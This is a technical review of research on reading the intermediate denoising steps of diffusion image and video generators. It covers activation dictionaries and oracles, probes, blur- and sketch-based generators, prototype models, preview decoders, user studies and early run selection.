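Suppose an activation for "grass" has the values 0, 0, 5, 4 and 3.2 over five points, and the formula predicts 0.8 times the previous value. The unpredicted parts are 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, because the grass first appears at the third point and the later values follow from it. A dictionary trained on these unpredicted parts should contain entries tied to moments of change. In practice, 64% of the entries had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between points, compared with 4% in a dictionary trained on the raw activations.

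Yeung and colleagues tested their method's timing against a known answer, which few studies of activations do. They took 290 pairs of prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a tiger, and switched from the first to the second at one of four points. They then inferred when the switch had happened from the five dictionary entries whose strength changed most. The inference was correct in 60% of the 1,160 runs, compared with 25% for the dictionary trained on raw activations, the same as guessing. When they used the second prompt from the start, the method correctly placed the change at the first transition in 260 of 290 runs.

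The method can only locate a change to within ten steps, and it was wrong in 40% of the runs. It detects changes, but its five entries don't identify what kind of edit took place. Yeung and colleagues say the entries' meaning and causal role are still open questions.

Another way to work out what a concept means is to find what activates it most. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) adjusted a latent step by step to make one concept as active as possible, then decoded the result. A concept may respond to different things at different noise levels, so they first counted how often it was among the 20 most active concepts at each level. They chose up to three peaks in this count and made separate pictures for each.

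One concept produced diagonal brushstrokes at every peak. The pictures that activated it during ordinary use shared no object, only an easily missed diagonal arrangement. Another concept produced human figures at t = 621 (about 38% of the way through a run) and t = 381 but plain images at t = 121, which suggests that it responds to people mainly in the noisier part of the run. When the researchers skipped the dictionary and maximized single activations from the same layer, they got mixtures such as fur, noses and paws.

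These pictures are exaggerated, since the diagonal concept reached a strength of 10.6 but normally peaks at 3 to 4. The results cover one layer of one model. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged them by eye, so it would help to have people who don't know a concept's usual images describe what they see.

### Answering questions about an unfinished picture

A readout of early activations can also be a picture, as with preview decoders, or a sentence. Yamamoto and two colleagues used a single graphics processor to build the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, which answers questions such as "What is the person holding?" about a picture that the generator hasn't finished. It reads Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer that predicts velocity.

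They recorded activations at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28-step runs. At step 6, the noise level is 0.913 on the rectified-flow scale from 0 to 1. If the image latent varies as much as the noise, the image accounts for only about 0.9% of the noisy latent's variance at step 6, about 9% at step 13 and about 57% at step 21.

The activations from one layer form a grid of 1,024 positions with 1,536 numbers each. A small network condenses this grid into 64 vectors, which replace 64 placeholder words in front of the question. Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, then writes the answer. The researchers trained the condensing network together with a small set of extra weights in the language model, using about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated images. Each of the three steps has its own version of the system, which took about nine days to train.

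Some of the questions concern details that the prompt states. Others concern details that the generator had to supply. For the prompt "capital letter a", for instance, one question asks for the color of the letter, which turned out to be dark green. The test used 3,000 questions of each type about 1,000 new images. These are the results at step 6, with the AI model Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge:

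| Source of the answers | Details in the prompt | Details not in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Oracle with activations from the wrong run | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision-language model looking at the clean-image estimate | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The oracle got more than a third of the unstated details right without any activations, so many of them are easy to guess. Giving it activations from the same run raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points. Activations from another run added almost nothing for these questions, so the oracle must be using information about the particular run and not just general knowledge of what pictures contain.

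The comparison with the vision-language model is fairer than the one with MiDaS because it uses the clean-image estimate, the most readable image available at that step. It still favors the oracle, which was trained on millions of questions about unfinished pictures, while the vision-language model had no special training on blurry estimates. Such training might close part of the gap.

Different types of detail became readable at different steps. Accuracy on questions about placement, lighting, viewpoint and whether something was present improved little after step 6. Accuracy for materials and colors improved mostly between steps 6 and 13, and for the number of objects mostly between steps 13 and 21. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the oracle can't extract it, so a late improvement doesn't show that the color of a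 hat was still undecided at step 6.

They also tested whether the generator uses what the oracle reads. They trained small adjustments to the generator's weights so that the oracle, reading step 6, would give a desired answer such as "a pencil sketch". If the oracle relied on meaningless patterns, this would change its answers but not the pictures. They tried eight styles and settings with 32 prompts each, and compared methods at equal amounts of overall visual change. At the strictest limit on that change, the pictures had the desired attribute 41% of the time, compared with 17% for Concept Sliders, an existing method that learns from pairs of phrases, and 16% when the vision-language model took the oracle's place. At the loosest limit, the gap between the oracle and Concept Sliders was smaller, at 81% and 76%. The researchers used the same prompts to choose the strength of each adjustment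 and to score the results, so all these rates may be somewhat high.

In another test, they used the oracle to rank 1,375 parts of the generator by their influence on an attribute, such as whether the subject is wet or dry. They then replaced the outputs of the top four parts with those from a run with the other value. This changed the attribute in 56% of the pictures, compared with 8% for four random parts and 33% for parts ranked with the vision-language model. Replacing the oracle's top 32 parts changed it in 86%. Because the replacements lasted for the whole run, the test shows which parts matter but not when they matter.

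### Whether the prompt gives the answer away

The network receives the prompt at every step, so its activations contain information about the prompt from the start. A readout could detect the word "horse" and predict a horse in the middle of the picture, even if the network had computed nothing about that particular horse.

A guess based on the prompt and typical pictures is unlikely to explain the results for outlines, because a prompt seldom specifies where an object's edges will be and an average overlap of 0.84 is too precise. Guessing is a more serious concern for the overlap of 0.26 that Tinaz and colleagues measured at the first step, where the latent is pure noise. Their best evidence against it comes from activations that the network computes without the prompt, as part of classifier-free guidance. At the first step these depend only on the starting noise, and the researchers could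 still extract a coarse layout from them, though less accurately. This suggests that the noise influences the layout from the start. But fixed patterns in the activations, such as a concept that is always active along the top edge, could produce some overlap here too.

Yamamoto and colleagues gave the prompt to a language model and asked it the same questions. It got roughly 80% to 90% of the details stated in the prompt right, far more than the oracle, so correct answers about those details are weak evidence of how far a picture has developed. For unstated details, the oracle did better at every step, even against a vision-language model given both the prompt and the clean-image estimate.

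However, the language model was at an important disadvantage, because the oracle had trained on half a million pictures from this generator and could have learned its tendencies, such as which backgrounds it usually draws behind a doctor. A language model trained on the same questions, with the prompt in place of the activations, would be a better control. An even better test would be to generate many pictures from one prompt with different starting noise and check whether the answers match each picture, since neither the prompt nor the generator's tendencies could help tell those pictures apart. The training data contain only one picture per prompt, but the same oracle could be tested this way without further training, and so could the first-step maps of Tinaz and colleagues.

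Text and image are also hard to separate inside a diffusion transformer, where they influence each other in every layer. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) concludes that the meaning of a prompt doesn't simply stay with the tokens that encode it. Information also moves from image to text. According to Yamamoto and colleagues, Dahary and colleagues (October 2026) found that activations at text token positions contain substantial information about the final image even at early steps. A researcher therefore can't isolate the prompt's contribution just by reading only the image positions.

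*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, so the prompt gave the model no information about the image, and trained small classifiers on the activations. The classifiers identified cat and dog breeds best at t = 25, when an image is almost clean, with 88.6% accuracy compared with 86.9% at t = 200. Broader categories, such as ships and elephants, were easiest to identify at about t = 200. This agrees with the idea that general categories survive more noise than fine distinctions do. However, the experiments went no higher than t = 500, so they cover only the second half of a run, and the classifiers were much larger than the linear probes used for depth.

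### From U-Nets to transformers

Most of these results come from versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which are U-Nets from 2022. Tinaz and colleagues expect other designs to learn similar concepts because they attribute the concepts mainly to the training objective, but the evidence so far is mixed.

The oracle provides the best support, since it finds early layout information in a transformer, although Yamamoto and colleagues tested only one generator. Yeung and colleagues' dictionary also works on a transformer, but that model generates images from category names instead of prompts. When they switched the category at one of three points, a classifier using the dictionary identified the point 80% of the time, compared with 51% using a dictionary shared across all steps and 33% by guessing. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes probes that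 predict the finished image's quality from coarse structure after about 20% of the steps, and presents them as suitable for any network design.

Kim and colleagues found that the two designs store spatial information differently. When they displayed the main patterns in a U-Net's activations as colors, separate objects had separate colors. In a transformer called DiT, the colors blended and showed no clear regions. A probe that examines each position separately, like the one for outlines, might therefore do worse on such a model even if the same information is present. DiT was also more sensitive to noise. Its best layer matched the U-Net's 88.6% on pet breeds at t = 25 but fell to 83.0% at t = 200.

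What a transformer denoises and what it predicts can matter even more. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares how well linear probes on several transformers, none given a category label, identify which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a noisy input belongs to. At 50% noise, the probe was right 81.07% of the time for a model that denoises the features of DINO, an image-recognition network, and 4.56% of the time for one that denoises pixels. Both models predict velocity. DINO's features already make classes easy to tell apart, so much of the 81% may come from the input rather than the transformer's computation. Pixel models did much better when they predicted the clean image instead of the velocity. A low probe score may therefore reflect what the network has to output more than how far the picture has developed.

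## Models and add-ons built to have readable steps

Some researchers have built generators whose steps a person can follow, or trained add-ons that display each step of an ordinary generator in readable form. Researchers use probes and oracles, by contrast, on generators that weren't designed to be readable.

### Blur instead of noise

The most direct approach is to stop using noise. Bansal, Borgnia and colleagues (2022), in *Cold Diffusion*, replaced it with other kinds of damage, including blur, masking and lower resolution. Write D(x, s) for a picture x damaged to severity s. The researchers train a network R to recover the clean picture from any D(x, s). At each step of generation, the network guesses the finished picture, x̂0 = R(x_s, s), and the sampler computes

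x_{s−1} = x_s − D(x̂0, s) + D(x̂0, s−1)

A simpler rule would apply slightly less damage to the guess at each step and continue from there, but with blur this produced artifacts that built up from step to step. The longer formula helps because it can cancel errors in the guess. Suppose the damage darkens a pixel by 2 units per level. A pixel that started at 100 stands at 80 at level 10, and should be 82 at level 9. If the network wrongly guesses 90 for the clean value, the simple rule gives 90 − 18 = 72, which is further from 82 than the current 80. The longer formula subtracts the guess with level-10 damage and adds the guess with level-9 damage, giving 80 − 70 + 72 = 82. Blur behaves like this only approximately, and mainly near the end of a run.

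With blur, the last two terms of the formula contain only the band of detail that blurring removed between levels s−1 and s. The change between steps is therefore readable too, whereas in an ordinary diffusion run it often looks like static or a very faint picture.

A fully blurred picture is a single flat color. To generate a new face, the sampler draws a random color from the range of average colors in the training set and then deblurs it. The results looked good but varied little, since three color values were the only random input. Bansal and colleagues fixed much of this by adding a trace of noise to the flat color. These are the FID scores for 128-pixel pictures, where lower is better:

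| Type of damage | Human faces | Animal faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise, re-estimated at each step | 23.11 | 20.59 |
| Gaussian noise, one fixed pattern | 59.91 | 25.62 |
| Blur, flat color only | 97.00 | 93.05 |
| Blur, flat color with a trace of noise | 49.45 | 54.68 |
| Masking | 90.14 | – |
| Lower resolution | 92.91 | – |

The best version with blur scored more than twice as badly as the best version with noise. The noise added to the blur version also undercuts Lakhani and colleagues' claim that this kind of damage makes each generation step interpretable. Its standard deviation is 0.002, less than one gray level on an ordinary screen, and the rest of the run is deterministic. If two runs start from the same beige and produce different faces, the cause must be differences too small to see. A viewer can see what the picture looks like at each step, but not what made it turn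 into that particular face.

Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022), in *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation*, put the randomness into the steps instead. Their forward process treats brightness as heat spreading across a metal plate:

∂u/∂t = Δu

Here u is the brightness at a point, and Δu measures how far that brightness lies below the average around it. Fine patterns fade much faster than broad ones. After a blur half as wide as the picture, a gradual change in brightness from one side to the other keeps 29% of its strength, while a pattern that makes one full wave across the picture keeps 0.7%. Each run starts from a training image blurred about this much, so the broad lighting in the run's images may be left over from a real photograph.

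One step of generation is

u_{k−1} = u_k + f_θ(u_k, k) + δ · z

where f_θ is the network's correction, which makes the picture slightly sharper, and z is fresh noise. The noise is faint, at about three gray levels, but the model can't do without it. When the researchers set δ to zero, the run sharpened the starting blur into a shape and added no new detail. When they trained the network without any noise, it produced random images even for handwritten digits.

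A run begins with an almost flat picture, which gains large shapes and then smaller ones. This takes 200 steps for most of the datasets. When Rissanen and colleagues split a run in two, the two finished pictures differed less the later the split. When they kept the noise the same and changed only the starting color, they got nearly the same face in a different color scheme.

The heat model's blurry intermediate images are easier to interpret than an ordinary model's early clean-image estimates, which blend many possible pictures. Each intermediate is meant to be a blurred version of one finished picture. If training works as intended, a dark area on the left of an intermediate, for example, will still be there in the finished picture.

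Image quality was again worse. On CIFAR-10, the heat model had an FID of 18.96, compared with 3.17 for DDPM and 1.85 for the best method at the time. Rissanen and colleagues suggest that their U-Net may suit ordinary diffusion better than the heat model. *Blurring Diffusion Models* (Hoogeboom and Salimans, 2022) combines blur with ordinary noise. But widely studied generators since then, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, start from Gaussian noise, and most of the effort to improve picture quality has gone into models like them, so the gap between blur-based generators and the best current ones is probably wider than in 2022.

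### A sketch, then colors, then the picture

*ToddlerDiffusion* (Abdelrahman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) kept the noise but split generation into three stages. The first produces a line sketch, the second fills in flat patches of color, called the palette, and the third turns the palette into a finished picture. A person can look at the sketch and change it before the later stages continue from it.

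Existing edge detectors turned photographs into line drawings, so nobody had to draw sketches for training. For the palettes, a segmentation network divided each photograph into regions, and a simple program filled each region with its dominant color.

The second and third stages use a process called a Schrödinger bridge, which starts from the previous stage's output instead of pure noise. If y is the sketch and x0 is the palette, the training mixture is

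x_t = (1−α_t) · x0 + α_t · y + σ_t · ε, with σ_t² = α_t − α_t²

This equals the sketch at α_t = 1 and the palette at α_t = 0. At α_t = 0.5, it is half sketch and half palette, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The readable images are therefore the outputs of the stages, since the steps within each stage are noisy.

The sketch stage works differently because more than 80% of a typical sketch is black. It starts from scattered bright points on a black background and gradually joins them into outlines.

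Unlike the blur-based models, this one didn't sacrifice image quality. Abdelrahman and colleagues report an FID about one point better than that of a standard latent diffusion model on pictures of churches and faces, with a network that is a third of the size and samples twice as fast. The comparison is with their own version of the standard model, because they had trouble reproducing its published results. They attribute the efficiency to the shorter distance each stage has to cover. They could also train the model with only 10 noise levels instead of 1,000, with little loss of quality.

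The sketch is more clearly part of the computation than anything a probe extracts, because the next stage receives it as input. But a reader can't assume that the final picture depends on any given line. Abdelrahman and colleagues present it as an advantage that the picture changes little when a sketch loses some of its lines. A reader who wants to know why the church has two towers can trace them back to the sketch, but must then explain the noisy run that produced the sketch.

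### Named visual parts

*Patronus* (Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli, 2025) builds a list of visual patterns, called prototypes, into the generator. Examples include curly hair and a white collar. An encoder measures how strongly each prototype is present in a picture, and a DDPM generates a picture from those measurements.

The encoder is a small network with four layers. It converts each patch of the picture into 128 numbers, and each prototype is also a list of 128 numbers. For a 64-pixel face, the patches are 14 pixels wide and there are 100 prototypes. The encoder finds the patch closest to prototype j and turns the squared distance d² into a score:

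s_j = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 10 gives a score of about 0.1, while a squared distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4. The denoising network receives all 100 scores at every step. Both parts learn together from the usual error in the predicted noise, without any labels. To generate a picture from scratch, a second diffusion model first makes up a set of scores.

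Since the prototypes have no names, people have to work out what each one means. The researchers raise a prototype's score to the highest level seen in a sample of pictures, generate the picture again, and look at the patch that best matches the prototype. They wrote short descriptions for most prototypes, such as "blue background" or "bald", but left some blank. When they trained the model twice from different starting weights, most prototypes in one version had a close match in the other, so most of the patterns aren't due to chance in one training run.

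Dey and Saikia also use prototypes with their breast MRI generator, but they use them to link each generated scan to representative training samples. These links show which real scans the generated one resembles, but not whether those scans influenced it or when any feature appeared during the run.

To find when a prototype appears during a run, Weng and colleagues generate a picture twice, once normally and once with that prototype's score raised. At each step they pass both clean-image estimates through the encoder and compare the scores. The score for "white collar" rose sharply near t = 700 of 1,000, about 30% of the way through, and the score for "curly hair" rose sharply near t = 200, about 80% of the way through. Averages over 100 pictures showed the same general order. Broad patches of color appeared before fine texture, and almost nothing appeared in the first fifth of the run.

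These times show when curls became detectable in the clean-image estimate, which may be later than when curly hair was determined, because the network received the raised score at the first step. Early estimates are too blurry to contain curls, as the frequency argument predicts, so the encoder couldn't have detected them much sooner. To learn when curly hair is determined, the researchers would have to raise the score partway through the run, as others have done with prompts.

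The abstract of *Patronus*, presented at ICLR 2026, calls the model's interpretability faithful. In the main test, raising a prototype's score increased that score in the finished picture by about 0.35 on average and left the other prototypes' scores nearly unchanged. But the same encoder defined the prototypes and measured the result, so the test shows control over that encoder's scores but doesn't show that people would agree about what changed.

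A test with a captioning model gives some independent support. Weng and colleagues used the model to caption 672 pictures before and after they raised the score for curly hair, and the word "curly" appeared 409 more times in the later captions. When they raised the prototype for heavy eye make-up, the captions never included the make-up but contained more words about gender.

The researchers then planted a false correlation in the training data to see whether the prototypes would expose it. They selected celebrity portraits so that everyone with blonde or brown hair was smiling and nobody with black hair was. After training the model on these portraits, they raised the black-hair prototypes for eight example faces, and every face stopped smiling. A person who only wanted to darken someone's hair would notice this side effect at once.

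This is a useful demonstration, but the researchers knew which pattern they had planted. The scores alone showed little sign of it. Correlations between six hair-color prototypes and the smile prototype ranged from −0.01 to 0.19, even though every training picture followed the pattern. Someone who didn't already suspect a link between hair and smiling would have to change prototypes one by one and look at the results. A fairer test would give the trained model to people who didn't know about the pattern and count how many found it.

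A single prototype can also mix several features. Prototype 82 looks like eye make-up but is also the best single predictor of both eyeglasses and rosy cheeks. Age and gender are harder to find in any one prototype, probably because a 14-pixel patch shows too little of a face. When Weng and colleagues kept all the scores fixed and changed the noise, hair color and clothing stayed the same, but some faces changed age and one changed from female to male. So the 100 scores leave out important parts of the picture, which depend on the noise.

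Weng and colleagues compare the image quality of their model with that of DiffAE and InfoDiff, two earlier generators that also use an encoder to summarize a picture.

| Dataset | DiffAE | InfoDiff | Patronus | Patronus with scores from real test pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA faces | 22.7 | 23.6 | 14.6 | 4.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 8.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.1 | 32.7 | 32.9 | 8.0 |
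| FFHQ faces | 31.6 | 31.2 | 37.3 | 24.1 |

When it generates pictures from scratch, the model is better on one dataset, about equal on another and worse on two. The results in the last column are much better, but there the model copies the scores of real pictures, which already contain most of the information about what to draw. The table doesn't include an ordinary DDPM of the same size, so it can't show how much the prototypes reduce image quality.

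### A preview at any step

Someone who wants to keep an existing generator can attach a decoder that reads its activations and displays a preview. *DiffusionBrowser* (Hong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this for the video generator Wan 2.1. Besides ordinary color, its preview shows depth, surface normals (the direction each surface faces), base color without lighting, roughness, and how metallic each surface is. The preview is meant to let people stop a bad run early, so it has to be fast and available near the start.

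They first checked that the generator's blocks contained information about depth and the other scene properties. They generated 1,000 videos and used an existing network, DiffusionRenderer, to estimate these properties in the finished videos. They then trained linear probes to predict the estimates from each of the generator's 30 blocks at each of 50 steps. Accuracy for these properties leveled off between steps 5 and 15, much as it did for depth in Stable Diffusion, and was highest in the middle blocks. Accuracy for ordinary color kept improving until the last step.

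A larger single decoder blurred the areas around fast movements, such as waving hands. Hong and colleagues call this the superposition problem. The cause is the same averaging that blurs early clean-image estimates, so a hand that could still go up or down appears faintly in both places.

They reproduced the problem with tiny four-frame clips in which a white dot moves left, moves right or stays still. A real clip contains four bright dots, one per frame. Clean-image estimates after 200 of 1,000 steps contained 5.0 on average, and clips from a one-step distilled model contained 8.2. When the dot's starting place also varied, the estimates contained only 0.7, because averaging over the possible positions made the dot too faint to count as bright anywhere.

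Their solution is to train four decoders, or branches, side by side, with a loss of the form

L = 10 · L_average + L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4

Each branch has its own loss, which favors a sharp picture of one outcome over a blurry blend of several. The first term penalizes the squared error between the average of the four branches and the target. This keeps the branches from all producing the same outcome, since the average is only right if the branches cover the possibilities. In the experiment with dots, individual branches drew 4.0 dots per clip, the correct number. Without the first term, the branches covered fewer outcomes.

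The dots are an easier case because the training program had access to every possible clip and could compare each branch with the nearest one. For a real video, each set of activations comes with only one finished result. The four branches lowered the error by only 3% to 7% compared with a single decoder of the same depth.

The preview also uses the average of the four branches. If the hand is up in two branches and down in the other two, the average again has two faint hands. Displaying the branches separately, or marking where they differ, would show the viewer which parts of the scene are not yet settled.

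### How good the previews are

The decoder takes 0.53 seconds for a four-second video, while the generator's own decoder takes 4.69 seconds to turn the clean-image estimate into pixels. The difference is partly because a preview measures only about 208 × 120 pixels and has a quarter of the frames.

Hong and colleagues also measured how closely each display matched the finished video. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures pixel error, and a gain of 3 means the squared error has halved. For LPIPS, lower is better.

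| Share of steps completed | PSNR, clean-image estimate | PSNR, preview | LPIPS, clean-image estimate | LPIPS, preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 12.07 | 14.75 | 0.751 | 0.689 |
| 8% | 15.65 | 17.16 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| 10% | 16.98 | 18.03 | 0.433 | 0.466 |
| 16% | 19.59 | 19.58 | 0.279 | 0.373 |
| 20% | 20.69 | 20.19 | 0.224 | 0.343 |

The researchers emphasize that the decoder's preview has lower pixel error than the plain clean-image estimate until 16% of the steps are done. By LPIPS, which usually agrees better with what people see, the estimate catches up at 8% and is ahead at 10%, the point they chose for their main comparison. So for ordinary color, the decoder helps for about the first four of 50 steps. It stays useful for longer because it also shows depth and surfaces, which the estimate doesn't show directly.

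In a study, 35 people each compared the two kinds of preview for ten videos. They preferred the new previews 74.6% of the time for predicting the content, 72.9% for freedom from artifacts and 76.9% for showing the scene clearly. But they could see the finished video, so they were judging which preview matched it rather than predicting its content. They could also consult the extra depth and surface maps, so the study doesn't show whether they would have preferred the color previews alone.

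### Reading the generator or guessing the result

The decoder is a separate model from the generator, trained to predict what DiffusionRenderer would estimate from the finished video. Its previews can therefore look convincing without matching anything the generator uses.

The linear probes help distinguish the two possibilities. At 10% of the steps, a single linear layer reached a PSNR of 17.96 for ordinary color, almost the same as the full decoder's 18.03. Because the probe is so simple, most of what the color preview shows must already be in the activations. The full decoder did better on depth (16.95 against 15.52) and much better on metallic surfaces (16.42 against 11.22). That extra accuracy could come from information that a linear layer can't extract, or from what the decoder has learned about how scenes usually look.

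In some examples, the preview showed more plausible shapes than the estimates it was trained on. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator's activations contain a reliable picture of the scene, but the decoder could equally be smoothing over errors that don't recur from one video to the next. A preview that always looks plausible makes the generator's mistakes harder to catch, because the decoder might show a six-fingered hand with five fingers.

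The researchers also changed the activations so that the preview matched a chosen target, then let the run continue. They could recolor a scene or alter its depth this way, which suggests that the generator uses some of what the decoder reads. But a sphere they added to one scene dissolved in later steps, and they don't report how often such changes lasted. They attribute failures like this partly to their small decoder and partly to activations unlike any the generator normally produces. The dissolving sphere is also consistent with the decoder having responded to a pattern that the generator doesn't use.

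As with the oracle of Yamamoto and colleagues, the comparison with the clean-image estimate favors the activations, because only the preview decoder was trained on unfinished runs. Training the same four-branch decoder on clean-image estimates would show how much of the preview comes from the activations and how much a second model can infer from the blurry estimates.

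## Whether readable steps help people, and what they are used for

A display of the denoising steps can succeed in three ways: it may help a person understand how the generator works, it may let a person predict the finished picture from an early step, or it may let a program predict the picture without anyone looking. Each needs its own test, because someone could recognize a horse at step 5 without knowing what a denoising step is, and a program could flag a bad run using numbers that mean nothing to a person. Most of the successes researchers have measured so far are predictions made by programs.

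### Learning how a generator works

*Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) presents a website that explains Stable Diffusion to people with little knowledge of AI. A user picks one of 13 prepared prompts and watches an animation of noise turning into a picture. A "timestep controller" lets the user go to any denoising step. The website also has expandable diagrams, settings for the guidance scale and the starting noise, and a comparison of two prompts that differ by a few words.

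Lee and colleagues recruited 56 people online who were interested in image generators but said they knew little about AI. Each participant used both the website and a popular blog post about Stable Diffusion, and half started with the blog post. Afterward, 44 of the 56 preferred the website. All participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explained various topics.

| Topic | Website | Blog post |
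| --- | --- | --- |
| How the prompt guides the picture | 4.18 | 3.55 |
| Guidance scale | 4.29 | 2.91 |
| Random seed (the starting noise) | 4.25 | 2.88 |
| Effect of changing the prompt | 4.16 | 2.86 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the website offers "substantial learning benefits", but these ratings measure how much people felt they had learned. Participants also answered three quiz questions after each tool, but only to prove they had used it. One question asked which guidance scales the website supports. Lee and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than two questions right for either tool, so the quiz can't show which tool taught more.

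The study also didn't isolate the step display. Everyone used the whole website, which differed from the blog post in interactivity and technical depth as well as in how it showed the steps. The only separate evidence is a usefulness rating for each of eight features. The two lowest ratings, though still favorable, were for the timestep controller (3.98) and a map of how the image changes over the steps (3.96), while the animations got 4.48. Researchers could test the step display by removing it for half the participants and then asking everyone a question such as whether changing the prompt at the last step would change a horse's pose.

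The 35-person study by Auman and colleagues also relied on participants' own sense of how well they understood, and *EvolvED* includes no user test.

### How early people recognize a picture

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how early people can recognize the content of a generator's noisy intermediates or clean-image estimates. *Beyond Surface Statistics* states that a viewer "can barely capture any meaningful information" from the early decoded images, but it tested those images on computer vision networks, which failed, and not on people. Lemke and KC judged by eye when objects appeared, and they knew the prompts. Viewers almost certainly see nothing in x_t at the first few steps because the noise is so strong, but these observations don't establish when an ordinary viewer first recognizes an object.

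The closest experiments come from vision science. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision* describes a test in which 20 people watched 800 photographs of objects emerge one at a time from random noise. The photograph's share of the mix started at 0 and rose by 0.025 every 400 milliseconds, so a complete reveal would take 16 seconds. Viewers pressed a key as soon as they thought they could name the object's category, and earlier correct answers earned more money. They were right 90.3% of the time. They also marked the parts of the picture they had relied on, which researchers could compare with a saliency map.

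This display is fairly similar to watching x_t in a pixel-based generator, because x_t in a deterministic run is close to a cross-fade between the starting noise and the finished picture. It is less like watching a latent model, whose decoder can turn noise into patches and textures. It doesn't cover clean-image estimates, which are blurry instead of grainy. Researchers could use the same method with frames from real runs, hide the prompts, and compare the two kinds of image.

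Practice may matter too. *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* describes a follow-up in which people trained on such pictures over four sessions and were tested before and after on how much noise they could tolerate. A researcher who has looked at thousands of noisy intermediates may not be a good guide to what a new user sees.

### Matching a preview to its finished picture

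The best test of whether people can link an early state to its result used previews. Livne, Malnick and Avidan (2026), in *PreFLOP*, run the first few steps normally, shrink the noisy latent, and let the generator finish the smaller version quickly. They shrink it by keeping only its low frequencies. This weakens the noise but leaves the broad shapes intact, so the smaller latent is cleaner than its noise level indicates. If t is the rectified-flow noise level and R is the reduction in width, the corrected level is

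τ = (t/R) / ((1−t) + t/R)

Halving the width at t = 0.9, for example, gives τ = 0.82, and the generator continues from there.

Livne and colleagues showed volunteers a preview and four finished outputs made from the same prompt with different starting noise, and asked which output was most similar to the preview. Twenty-five volunteers judged images and 25 judged videos. They could answer "Don't know", and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

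| Speed-up | Full-size steps, images | Correct, images | Full-size steps, videos | Correct, videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 5 of 30 | 87% | 13 of 50 | 100% |
| 5 times | 3 of 30 | 94% | 6 of 50 | 98% |
| 10 times | 1 of 30 | 54% | 3 of 50 | 70% |

All four pictures came from the same prompt, so knowing the prompt couldn't help. The rise from 87% to 94% is probably due to chance, since there were few matching trials at the lower speed-ups.

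The volunteers saw a finished small picture, which the generator had completed in nine further steps, so the results don't mean that people can read the third step of a run. They also had the four candidates in front of them, which made the task easier than describing the result in advance. The test does show that after three steps the low frequencies of the latent already contain enough for the generator to produce a recognizably similar picture. Livne and colleagues confirmed the importance of low frequencies by replacing the high ones with fresh noise halfway through full-size runs. This changed the finished pictures far less than using a different starting noise did, while replacing the low frequencies ruined them.

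They didn't repeat the matching test with clean-image estimates. Doing so would have directly measured how much a person can predict from an ordinary run. Hong and colleagues asked people which preview let them "predict the content" of a video, but the people could see the finished video as they answered.

Previews can save time even if users learn nothing about denoising. *Image Diffusion Preview with Consistency Solver* (2025) reports tests with human users and with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, in place of users. Checking quick previews before starting a 40-step run cut the average generation time by up to 55%, while the number of attempts rose only from 6.00 to 6.35. These previews were complete pictures made in a few steps, not frames from a longer run.

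There seems to be no comparable experiment on diagnosis, such as one testing whether Park and colleagues' heat maps help people work out why "singing" became headphones. Researchers could ask people, with and without the maps, to predict how removing a given word would change the picture, and then remove the word to check their predictions.

### Programs that pick the promising runs

People often generate several pictures from one prompt and keep the best. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* introduces Probe-Select, a program that tries to identify the best run after 20% of the steps. It reads activations from the third block of the expanding half of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 2, and from block 20 or 28 in the medium and large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. A small network combines these activations with the prompt and predicts how an automatic scorer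 will rate the finished picture. For each generator, the training set came from 500,000 pictures, five for each of 100,000 captions.

For ImageReward, a scorer trained on people's preferences, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.99 at 20% of the run. In the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation was 0.29 at 5% and 0.78 at 10%. Six of the other seven scorers had lower correlations at 20%, between 0.64 and 0.86.

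A correlation of 0.99 may overstate how well the program tells apart runs of the same prompt. Some prompts are harder than others, so if the calculation pools pictures from different prompts, a program could do well partly by recognizing the hard ones. The correlation fell to 0.66 without the part of the program's training that ties activations to the prompt. Calculating the correlation separately for the five pictures from each prompt would show how well the program tells those runs apart.

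The saving is simple to work out. If the program checks N runs after a fraction η of the steps and finishes K of them, the cost compared with finishing all N is

η + (1−η) · K/N

With five runs, one survivor and a check at 20%, the compute needed is 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 of that for five full runs, a saving of 64%. Getting one picture still takes as much compute as 1.8 full runs. In FLUX.1-dev, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.92 without selection to 1.79 with it. But in a second experiment on the same generator, the best of 10 runs scored only about 1.36 and the best of 100 about 1.45. These results are hard to reconcile, because more candidates should give a better winner.

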